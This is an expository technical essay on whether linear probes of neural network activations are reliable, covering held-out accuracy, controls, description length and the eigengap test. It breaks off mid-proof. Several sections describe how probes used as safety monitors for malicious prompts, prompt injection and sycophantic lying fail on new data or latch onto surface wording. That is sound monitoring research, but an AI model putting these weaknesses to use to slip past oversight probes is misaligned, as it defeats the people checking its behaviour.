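# Judging Before Deployment Whether a Probe of a Neural Network Is Reliable

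## What a probe is and what it means for one to be reliable

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input, such as whether a sentence contains a negation or whether a statement is false. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. Researchers use probes to learn what information a network carries and at which layer it becomes easy to extract. Developers have also begun to use them to monitor deployed models, since a probe adds almost no computation.

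Researchers usually report a probe's held-out accuracy as evidence that it works. This is its score on examples that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. It is a weak guide to how the probe will perform later. Probes with near-perfect held-out accuracy have failed on sentences containing the word "not" and on kinds of lying that were missing from the training examples. Researchers therefore want ex-ante diagnostics, which are quantities they can compute before deployment, and ideally before training the probe, to predict how far to trust it.

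Linear probes have gone by that name since October 2016. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks, and suggested thinking of the classifiers as thermometers placed throughout the model. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. In 2015 Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, had already trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The method spread quickly, and doubts followed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey that the journal *Computational Linguistics* published in 2022, asked whether a probe's score of 87.8 is high or low, and compared with what. The probe might have memorised its training set, and even if it had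 not, its score would not show whether the network uses the property. Controls such as scrambled labels and untrained networks address some of these problems, but they come after training. Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, criticised most probe evaluation as post hoc and proposed a condition to check beforehand.

### Activations, layers and a probe in two dimensions

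A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. This vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds its own output to it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The activations that a probe takes as input are usually a snapshot of this vector at one layer and one position. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as their main model, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. They took the snapshot at the last token of each statement, where the vector can contain information from the whole statement.

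To see how a probe works, suppose a model represents each statement as two numbers, $h = (h_1, h_2)$. False statements scatter around $(3, 0)$ and true ones around $(3, 2)$. Within each class, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. Plotted, the two classes form wide, flat clouds that overlap, with the true statements slightly higher.

A linear probe consists of a weight for each coordinate and a constant. It computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ and answers "true" when the score is positive, which amounts to drawing a straight line across the page. Logistic regression, the commonest way of choosing the line, first turns the score into a probability,

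$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

and then looks for the $w$ and $b$ that make the correct labels as probable as possible. More exactly, it minimises the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the right answer. A simple training procedure starts from zero weights, computes $p$ for every example, and moves $w$ a small step along $(y - p)\,h$ averaged over the examples, with $y$ equal to 1 for true and 0 for false. Examples that the probe already gets confidently right contribute almost nothing to the step. The loss is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

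With unlimited data from the two clouds, training gives $w = (0, 2)$ and $b = -2$. The boundary is the horizontal line $h_2 = 1$, halfway between the clouds, and the first coordinate gets no weight although it varies the most. A statement at $(5, 2.5)$ scores 3, which corresponds to a 0.95 probability of being true. Because the clouds overlap, even this ideal probe classifies only 84% of statements correctly.

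With real activations of 4,096 coordinates and a few hundred labelled examples, infinitely many weight vectors typically separate the training data perfectly, so the data alone do not determine the probe. The penalty on large weights (regularisation) selects one of these vectors.

### Mean, covariance and the spectrum

Several diagnostics ignore the probe and summarise the cloud of activations. The mean is the cloud's centre, here $(3, 1)$ if true and false statements are equally common. The covariance matrix records how the coordinates vary around that centre, with variances on the diagonal and joint variation off it. The uncentred second-moment matrix is the average of the same products without subtracting the mean first. For the two clouds together they are

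$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 18 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An eigenvector of such a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are called principal components. They are the orthogonal directions of greatest variance, in decreasing order, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. The list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. Here the first principal component is horizontal and accounts for 9 of the 11 units of variance, or 82%. The second is vertical and accounts for the other 2.

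All the information about truth lies in the second component, so a probe that used only the first principal component would do no better than chance. Of the second component's 2 units of variance, 1 is scatter within the classes and 1 comes from the distance between the class means (for balanced classes, a quarter of the squared distance). The label therefore accounts for 1 of the 11 units of total variance, or about 9%.

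The matrix $\Gamma$ has eigenvalues of about 18.6 and 2.4, and its leading direction tilts 11 degrees away from the horizontal, towards the mean. Centring removes the position of the whole cloud, but at least in a case like this, the covariance $\Sigma$ keeps the distance between the class means. Huang's test uses $\Gamma$ on the ground that covariance would remove structure related to the label, which does not happen here. The test compares the sampling error in the estimated matrix with the eigengap, the drop from the $k$-th eigenvalue to the next, which governs how well a sample can estimate the top $k$ directions.

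Spectra in real language models are often far steeper than the one in the example. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimension below 100 for its data, which were activations with 8,192 coordinates from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Thousands of coordinates barely vary, so a probe can put weight on them with little effect on its answers.

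### AUROC and the signal-to-noise ratio

Unlike accuracy, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold a probe uses to classify examples. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, 1 means the probe ranks every pair correctly, and a value near 0 means it ranks almost every pair in the wrong order.

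The signal-to-noise ratio $s$ of a probe is the distance between the two class means along the probe's direction, divided by the standard deviation within a class along that direction. In the example the means are 2 apart vertically and the standard deviation is 1, so $s = 2$.

When the scores in each class are Gaussian with equal variance, $s$ determines AUROC completely. Take one true and one false statement at random and subtract the second score from the first. In units of the within-class standard deviation, the difference has mean $s$ and variance 2, because two independent scatters add up. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

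$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A ratio of 1 gives 0.76, a ratio of 2 gives 0.92 and a ratio of 3 gives 0.98. Past that point large improvements in separation hardly register, which is one reason why two probes with "near-perfect" AUROC can differ a good deal in how much slack they have.

The formula is an old one from signal detection theory. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) proves a slightly more general version, in which the two classes may have different variances and $s$ uses their average. The Gaussian assumption concerns only the one-dimensional scores, so it is much weaker than assuming Gaussian activations. It held roughly on the paper's language-model data, where 73% of the skewness values were within 0.5 of zero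 and 79% of the kurtosis values within 1. The main exception was the data on sycophantic lying.

An auditor should not substitute AUROC for accuracy, though. Suppose that in deployment every point in the example moves up by 2, perhaps because the prompts have a different format. The shift doesn't change how the probe ranks the statements, so AUROC stays at 0.92. But the line at $h_2 = 1$ is now too low, so the probe calls most false statements true and accuracy falls from 84% to about 58%.

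### Four meanings of "reliable"

Belinkov remarked that researchers had taken good probe performance as a sign of a representation's quality, its readability, or the extractability of some information, often without defining any of these terms. "Reliable" is similarly vague. It covers at least four properties, and a probe can have one while lacking another.

**Repeatability** means that a fresh sample from the same source would give nearly the same probe. A probe can be very accurate without being repeatable. Some researchers look for the individual neurons responsible for a behaviour by training sparse probes, with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes the standard result that, among a group of correlated inputs, this penalty keeps some and discards the others more or less arbitrarily. Neurons in a language model are often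 correlated, so two teams could draw two samples from one source, reach the same accuracy and publish different lists of neurons. The representation would support a good probe, but the neurons each team found would depend partly on which sample it drew.

**Transfer** means that a frozen probe keeps its accuracy on data from a different source. The source data are what the probe was trained on, and the target data are what it will meet in use. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and from the fourth layer on the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. Sampling noise does not explain this result, because it would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, whereas these probes consistently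 ranked false statements above true ones. The reason is apparently that the early layers encode something closer to whether the named city and country belong together than to whether the sentence is true. A second sample of plain statements would presumably have led to the same probe and the same failure. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports less severe losses in production work, where activation probes struggle with long contexts and conversations of several turns.

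**Suitability** is a property of the representation more than of any one probe. It means that the activations will support a good new probe for a task that nobody has tried yet. In the experiments of Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one of them, including sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. The activations were therefore suitable, even though probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lying. Those probes had found a direction that did not transfer, so their low scores did not show that the model failed to encode its sycophantic lies in a form a linear probe could use.

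**Structural support** means that the probe's success justifies a claim about how the network organises the property, for instance that truth is one of the main axes of its representation. A probe can succeed without justifying such a claim. In the example of the two clouds above, the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.92 although the property accounts for only 9% of the variance. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a sharper example, in which a linear probe recovers the hidden variables almost perfectly from a network with random weights, although those variables explain only about a fifth of the variance in the features. Such a probe might work well as an instrument but would be poor evidence for a theory of the network.

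The distinction matters for reading the literature because papers often claim "reliability" in general in their title or abstract when they have validated a diagnostic against only one of these properties. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) tested 170 vision models to see whether random halves of a representation's coordinates place the same inputs close together. DINOv2, whose features work very well for new tasks, ranked in the bottom quarter for this kind of stability on five of six datasets, so choosing a model for new tasks by its stability would have ruled out one of the best.

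### Whether the network uses the property

None of the four properties settles whether the network itself relies on what the probe detects. Network and probe come from separate training runs, and information may sit in the activations without any later layer making use of it. To find out, one has to intervene: change the activations and watch the output. Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe among other methods, removes the probe's direction by subtracting from each activation its component along $w$,

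$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and then lets the network carry on from $\tilde{h}$. In the example this flattens both clouds onto a single horizontal line. If the network's behaviour changes, the removed component mattered. If nothing changes the result is ambiguous, since the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features out of 16,384. They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending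 on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Much of what this probe measured therefore had little effect on the model's answers. Likewise, in the truthfulness experiments, steering the model along the direction that classified best across all domains slightly worsened its answers, while steering along narrower, domain-specific directions improved them.

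How much this should worry an auditor depends on what the probe is used for. Barez and colleagues argue that a safety filter only needs to detect its target and doesn't have to identify the mechanism. That seems right, but if a probe tracks something merely correlated with the mechanism, there is less reason to expect it to keep working when conditions change.

### What data a diagnostic needs

Forecasts of a probe's reliability use different amounts of information, and an accurate forecast is less impressive if its inputs contained the answer. The spectrum, Raju's stability score and the quantities in Huang's eigengap test need the least, since they use only activations. For fixed activations, such diagnostics give the same score for every possible labelling, and no refinement can change that. If the points in the example are relabelled by whether $h_1$ exceeds 3, the best probe changes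 completely but the covariance matrix stays the same. Consistent with this limitation, Raju found that the relation between stability and the variability of probes trained on random subsets of coordinates differed from dataset to dataset. Higher stability went with lower variability on five of six datasets, but only after Raju controlled for LogME, a score of how well the activations fit the labels.

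The next level adds labels for the source data. Held-out accuracy, the signal-to-noise ratio on source data and most measures of class geometry belong at this level. Forecasts about unseen targets are also possible here. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, scored 44 chest X-ray models by how much less their outputs differ between two images of the same patient than between images of different patients. The ranking by this score correlated at 0.84 to 0.86 with the ranking by AUROC on data from three outside sources. On a fourth dataset, which tested for pneumonia alone, the correlation was 0.31. The models were whole classifiers rather than probes, most of them fully fine-tuned, and a good ranking of models does not show whether a particular one is good enough. The theory behind the score also assumes that the shift between source and target is limited. Some such assumption is unavoidable,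 because source data can lack information about the target. For example, a collection of affirmative statements contains no information about how the word "not" changes the activations.

Unlabelled target data can show whether the activations have moved, and would have exposed the upward shift that ruined the threshold in the earlier example, but they cannot show whether the relation between activations and labels has changed. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the point formally. Unless one restricts how the target may differ from the source, more unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of the input distribution but leave the relation between inputs and labels undetermined. Suppose the target data form the same two flat clouds as before. AUROC is 0.92 if the upper cloud still holds the true statements and 0.08 if it now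 holds the false ones. The two cases look identical without labels, and the negated statements show that something like the second does occur. Using unlabelled target data also does not guarantee a better forecast in practice. In the X-ray comparison, two established methods that use target images averaged rank correlations of 0.38 and 0.32, against 0.72 for the score computed from source images alone.

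With labelled target data, the forecasts become very accurate. The similarity measure of Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte has a nearly linear relationship with AUROC on the target, explaining at least 93% of the variation in every condition they tried. But the measure compares the candidate probe with a reference probe trained on labelled target data, a requirement they list as a limitation. Anyone who has those labels can run the frozen probe on the same examples and measure its AUROC directly. With 100 true and 100 false statements, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.8 is about 0.03, which leaves very little to forecast. The measure can still help explain a failure, for instance by showing that the two probes point in different directions within the few dimensions where the target data vary.

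## Held-out accuracy, its controls and a case where it misled

Auditors seldom have labelled target data, because the inputs that the probe will be used on do not exist yet. Researchers therefore use held-out accuracy instead, splitting the labelled source data at random into a training set and a test set. They then repeat this with other random seeds, which change the split, the probe's starting weights or both. In cross-validation, a common variant, they divide the data into five or ten parts and use each part once as the test set.

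### The case for held-out accuracy

This procedure deserves its popularity. It tests the exact probe that the auditor plans to use, so the result reflects any badly chosen penalty or bug in the training code. It works for any kind of probe and any shape of activations. Its only real assumption is that the test examples are drawn independently from the same source as future examples.

Under that assumption the error of the estimate is easy to compute. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained a probe to recognise malicious prompts from the activations of Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open-weight model from Google. It scored 98.8% on held-out prompts, of which there were at most about 200. The textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would run past 100% here, so Wilson's version is the better choice. For a measured accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ examples,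 with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p = 0.988$ and $n = 200$ this comes to $0.979 \pm 0.018$, or 96.1% to 99.6%.

The interval holds only if the test examples played no part in building the probe. Researchers break this condition, often without noticing, when they train a probe at every layer and report the best test score. Suppose probes at all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 90%. On 200 test examples, each measured score has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the highest of 32 independent scores would be about 94%. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers give similar scores. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that must decide whether to intervene or stay silent, avoids this problem with nested cross-validation, which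 chooses the layer using only the training data and leaves the test set untouched until the end.

Training a probe with several random seeds helps avoid reading too much into small differences in accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained part-of-speech probes on two layers of ELMo, a language model from 2018. With one seed, the probe on the first layer was more accurate (97.48% against 97.31%), but with another, the probe on the second layer was (97.48% against 97.38%).

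### Control tasks

A probe's accuracy, however precisely measured, does not show how the probe achieves it. A part-of-speech probe could use grammatical information in the activations, or it could identify the word and assign the tag that word usually had in training. Testing on held-out sentences does not distinguish these explanations, because most of the words in those sentences also occur in the training sentences.

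*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to tell whether a probe's accuracy comes from the representation or from memorisation by the probe. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it memorised far more but gained only 0.1 points on the real tags. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and barely lowered it on the real ones.

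High selectivity is evidence that a flexible probe did not simply learn the task by itself. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unnatural, because "love" has to be always a noun or always a verb, and the best possible solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. A method that trains a prompt instead of a classifier scored 74% on random tags. This would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The tags are random but still depend on the word, and activations carry the word's identity, so a high control score can mean that words are easy to recognise in the activations rather than that the probe has too much capacity.

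Hewitt and Liang saw this effect when they compared layers of ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, so the probe's slightly higher accuracy there does not necessarily mean that the first layer represents grammar better.

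A control also tests only the shortcut it was designed for. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by estimating position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves any advantage from position and removes everything else the probe could learn. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore doesn't explain their accuracy, but this control can't rule out other shortcuts, such as the wording of the problem.

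### Description length

Voita and Titov measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations $h_i$, but only the sender has the labels $y_i$ and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If both share a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, an ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for that label, which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and 0.07 bits at $p = 0.95$. But the receiver does not have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

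The online code includes it indirectly. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use it to code the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, code the block after that, and continue to the end. The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

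where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after the first $t_i$ labels and $t_S$ is the size of the dataset. The code is short if a few examples are enough to learn the rule. The alternative, called the variational code, charges for the weights directly. It replaces them with a distribution $\beta$ and adds the divergence of $\beta$ from a fixed prior $\alpha$, $\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)$, to the expected cost of the labels.

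The two codes gave similar results, and both corrected a misleading result from accuracy. ELMo's bottom layer represents each word without its context. A probe of that layer scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random ones, so by accuracy the layer would seem to encode random tags better than grammar. The online code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, but their code was not shorter in any of the ten.

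A short code shows that the probe did not need a large number of weights or examples to get its score, but not that it learned the intended rule. If every malicious prompt in a dataset opened with the same phrase, a probe that detected the phrase could encode the labels in very few bits, and its code would be shorter than that of a probe that detected any subtler notion of harm.

### Random networks and text classifiers

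Another kind of control keeps the labels and randomises the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study of 2009 in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. For probes it recommends reinitialising the network's weights $B$ times, training a probe on each random network, and computing

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

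where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the accuracy of the probe on the trained network and $T_b$ its accuracy on the $b$-th random one. With 100 random networks the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

The paper's first experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews and BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes for positive or negative sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but did not significantly beat the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers. In a third experiment, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small research model. Probes on the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and probes on embeddings passed through random layers still explained about 38%. The final layers of the trained network did significantly better than the random layers, so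 training had added something, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Random networks do this well because they scramble their input but keep information about it. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) traces one such score to position. A probe on a randomly initialised Qwen3-32B predicted the dependencies between an agent's tool calls with an AUROC of 0.755. In the customer-service benchmark used, agents nearly always find the user, then fetch the order, then change it. Five features describing position alone reached 0.792, and adding the random network's activations to them lowered the score to 0.738.

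A random-network baseline thus tests whether training produced what the probe finds, which matters for structural support but less for a monitor. If the words of the input are enough to detect something, a probe that relies on them may work well enough, although a text classifier might do the same job without access to the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model's internals only if it beats a classifier that uses word frequencies in the question. In *Why2Speak*, the probes barely beat such a classifier before the model began to reason, but clearly beat it afterwards.

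None of these controls asks what happens when the prompts come from somewhere else.

### Probes for malicious prompts

Wang and colleagues tested probes for malicious prompts on seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a linear-style classifier, trained on the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. In the standard test, they combined one collection of malicious prompts with one of harmless prompts, took at most 500 from each, and held back 20% for testing. Accuracy exceeded 98% in every combination, as in earlier work.

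For the harder test, they trained the probes on harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection and malicious prompts from either ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval. They then ran the frozen probes on three unseen collections: Dolly, which contains only harmless prompts, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only malicious ones. Accuracy on the malicious collections is therefore the share of prompts the probe classifies as malicious at its default threshold. The table gives five of the 14 combinations of model and training set.

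| Model | Malicious training data | Held-out accuracy | Dolly prompts flagged (false alarms) | HarmBench prompts flagged | AdvBench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8% | 9.4% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemma-3-4b | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 15.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-3-27b | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
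| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The false alarms suggest that the threshold was not the only problem, unlike in the earlier example of the shifted clouds. If the probe still ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones, a threshold strict enough to miss 92.5% of HarmBench would produce hardly any false alarms. But the first probe in the table flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than HarmBench prompts. The same is true of nine of the 14 combinations, so recalibrating the threshold would not have fixed these probes.

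Other technical choices also made little difference. Wang and colleagues repeated the AdvBench test on three of the models with activations from the first and the middle layer, and the probes detected between 23% and 46% of the prompts. Versions of the same models without instruction tuning gave similar results.

### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned superficial patterns, but their evidence varies in strength. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, and gave them the same standard test. Most scored above 95%, and the lowest scored 84%. A classifier could therefore pass the test without a language model, but that does not show that the probes used the same cues as these classifiers.

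Rewritten prompts provide more direct evidence. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original malicious prompts flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. Logistic regression and a small neural network made the same mistake about as often. A probe that had learned to detect harm would have classified most of these prompts as harmless, even if some of the rewrites were clumsy.

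After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues infer that the probes depend on the phrasing of instructions. They may be right, but these probes also tend to call unfamiliar text harmless, which would produce the same improvement. Rephrasing prompts that were still malicious would have been a better test. The probes also flagged as malicious 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, so vocabulary apparently matters too.

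When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was malicious, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench, so they can evidently recognise harm. It is less clear whether the activations at the end of a bare prompt already contain that judgement, since a model might form it only when asked. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended an instruction to classify the prompt and read the activations after it. This raised AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points, with the largest gain on Llama-3.1-8B, which Wang and colleagues had also tested. But an instruction to sort prompts into classes named only A and B helped as much as one that named the classes malicious and benign, and David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

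Later work found the same drop, but its cause is less clear. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and repeatedly trained a probe on all but one of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from the training datasets and 0.912 on the datasets left out. Training on many sources evidently helps, although the probe still caught only 43% of HarmBench at the default threshold. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well by recognising the dataset, and a separate classifier identified the dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. But when Fomin removed 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because the probe used other features instead. He therefore does not claim that those shortcuts cause the gap.

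Changing the training data gives better evidence of cause. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes meant to detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in the documents or web pages an AI agent reads. On the standard test, position in the conversation and text length alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. They then added matched harmless examples to the training data and changed nothing else. The false-alarm rate on harmless text formatted like an attack fell from 92–98% to 3–16% in applications covered by the training data. In new applications, the false-alarm rate stayed low, but the detection rate depended on the model and the threshold.

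The problem also occurs in image networks. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe on an image network's activations to recognise a concept such as horses, then collected 50 images without horses that the probe wrongly accepted. They trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. Across 148 concepts, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the original concept, although they had never been shown it. Ordinary probes averaged 81%, and guessing would give 50%. Presumably both kinds relied heavily on scenery and other things that accompany the object, which also appeared in the held-out images.

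### Sampling error and change of source

Write $P$ for the source and $Q$ for the target. The gap between a frozen probe's accuracy in use and its measured held-out accuracy has two parts:

$$\text{acc}_Q - \widehat{\text{acc}}_P = \underbrace{(\text{acc}_P - \widehat{\text{acc}}_P)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(\text{acc}_Q - \text{acc}_P)}_{\text{change of source}}.$$

For the first Gemma probe on HarmBench, the gap is −91.3 points. Sampling error plausibly accounts for less than 3 of these points, based on the Wilson interval. HarmBench has no harmless prompts, which could account for a few more at most, since the probe made so few errors on the source data. The rest comes from the change of source. More held-out prompts from the same two collections would have shrunk the sampling error towards zero, but they would not have reduced or measured the effect of changing the source.

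Leaving out whole datasets, as Fomin did, does estimate the second term, but the sample size is then the number of datasets, which is never large. Fomin merged two related collections for this test, so his 105,000 prompts amount to 17 sources. The Llama probe's accuracy on them ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Its accuracy on an eighteenth source could easily fall anywhere in that range, or outside it if the source is unlike the other 17.

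## The eigengap test: theorem and procedure

Sampling error is the easier of the two terms to predict, because the source data contain the necessary information. The eigengap test, which Huang proposed in November 2025 under the name Spectral Identifiability Principle, is a way to diagnose it in advance. The test forecasts repeatability by counting a probe as stable if the error in the estimated second-moment matrix is smaller than the eigengap.

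The rule depends on a theorem whose proof chains four standard results. One of them needs a stronger condition than Huang imposes. With that condition, the error must be smaller than half the gap.

### The matrix, its gap and the margin condition

Huang calls the second-moment matrix, $\Gamma = \mathbb{E}[h h^\top]$, the Fisher operator. It is not the Fisher information of statistics, which averages products of the derivatives of a log-probability. (Confusingly, the appendix with the proof does define $\Gamma$ from such derivatives. The proof works either way, since it needs only an average of products $hh^\top$ of vectors of limited length.)

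Let the columns of $U$ be the top $k$ eigenvectors of $\Gamma$, which span the top-$k$ subspace, and let $\text{gap}(\Gamma) = \lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}$ be the eigengap.

An auditor has only a sample of $n$ activations, which gives an estimate $\hat\Gamma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i h_i^\top$ with top eigenvectors $\hat U$. The estimation error is $\Delta = \lVert \hat\Gamma - \Gamma \rVert_{\text{op}}$. Because both matrices are symmetric, $\Delta$ is the largest error in the estimated mean square of the activations along any direction. If $\lambda_k$ and $\lambda_{k+1}$ are close together, even a small error can reverse their order, and the sample's top-$k$ subspace will then contain a direction outside the true top-$k$ subspace.

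In the example of the two flat clouds, the gap for $k = 1$ is $18.6 - 2.4 = 16.2$. With 200 statements, $\Delta$ is typically about 1 to 2, or roughly a tenth of the gap. Most of this error comes from the horizontal coordinate, whose large spread makes its mean square hard to estimate.

The theorem concerns a particular kind of probe, one that classifies an activation $h$ from its projection onto a subspace. Huang's benchmark is the classifier $f_\star = \text{sign}(a^\top g)$, where $g = U^\top h$ is the projected activation and $a$ is the unit-length weight vector that makes the fewest mistakes on the label. The estimated probe keeps the same $a$ but uses the sample's subspace, so $\hat f = \text{sign}(a^\top \hat U^\top h)$.

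Huang also assumes a margin condition, which limits how many examples lie close to the benchmark's decision boundary. For some constants $C$ and $\kappa$ and every $t > 0$,

$$\Pr\left(|a^\top g| \le t\right) \le C\, t^{\kappa}.$$

For smooth, bell-shaped scores, $\kappa$ is 1. The ideal probe for the two clouds, with the score $h_2 - 1$, satisfies the condition with $\kappa = 1$ and $C = 0.48$, so at most about 5% of statements lie within 0.1 of the boundary.

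The condition comes from learning theory. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, used it to show that the gap between a classifier's error and the lowest possible error can shrink faster than $1/n$. Their version limits how often the probability of the label is close to one half. Huang's limits how often the probe's score is close to zero and does not involve the label, so Huang's conclusion is about disagreement between two classifiers rather than extra mistakes on the label.

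### How far the subspace can turn

The proof begins by bounding the angle $\Theta$ between the true and the estimated subspace (for $k > 1$, the largest of the principal angles between them):

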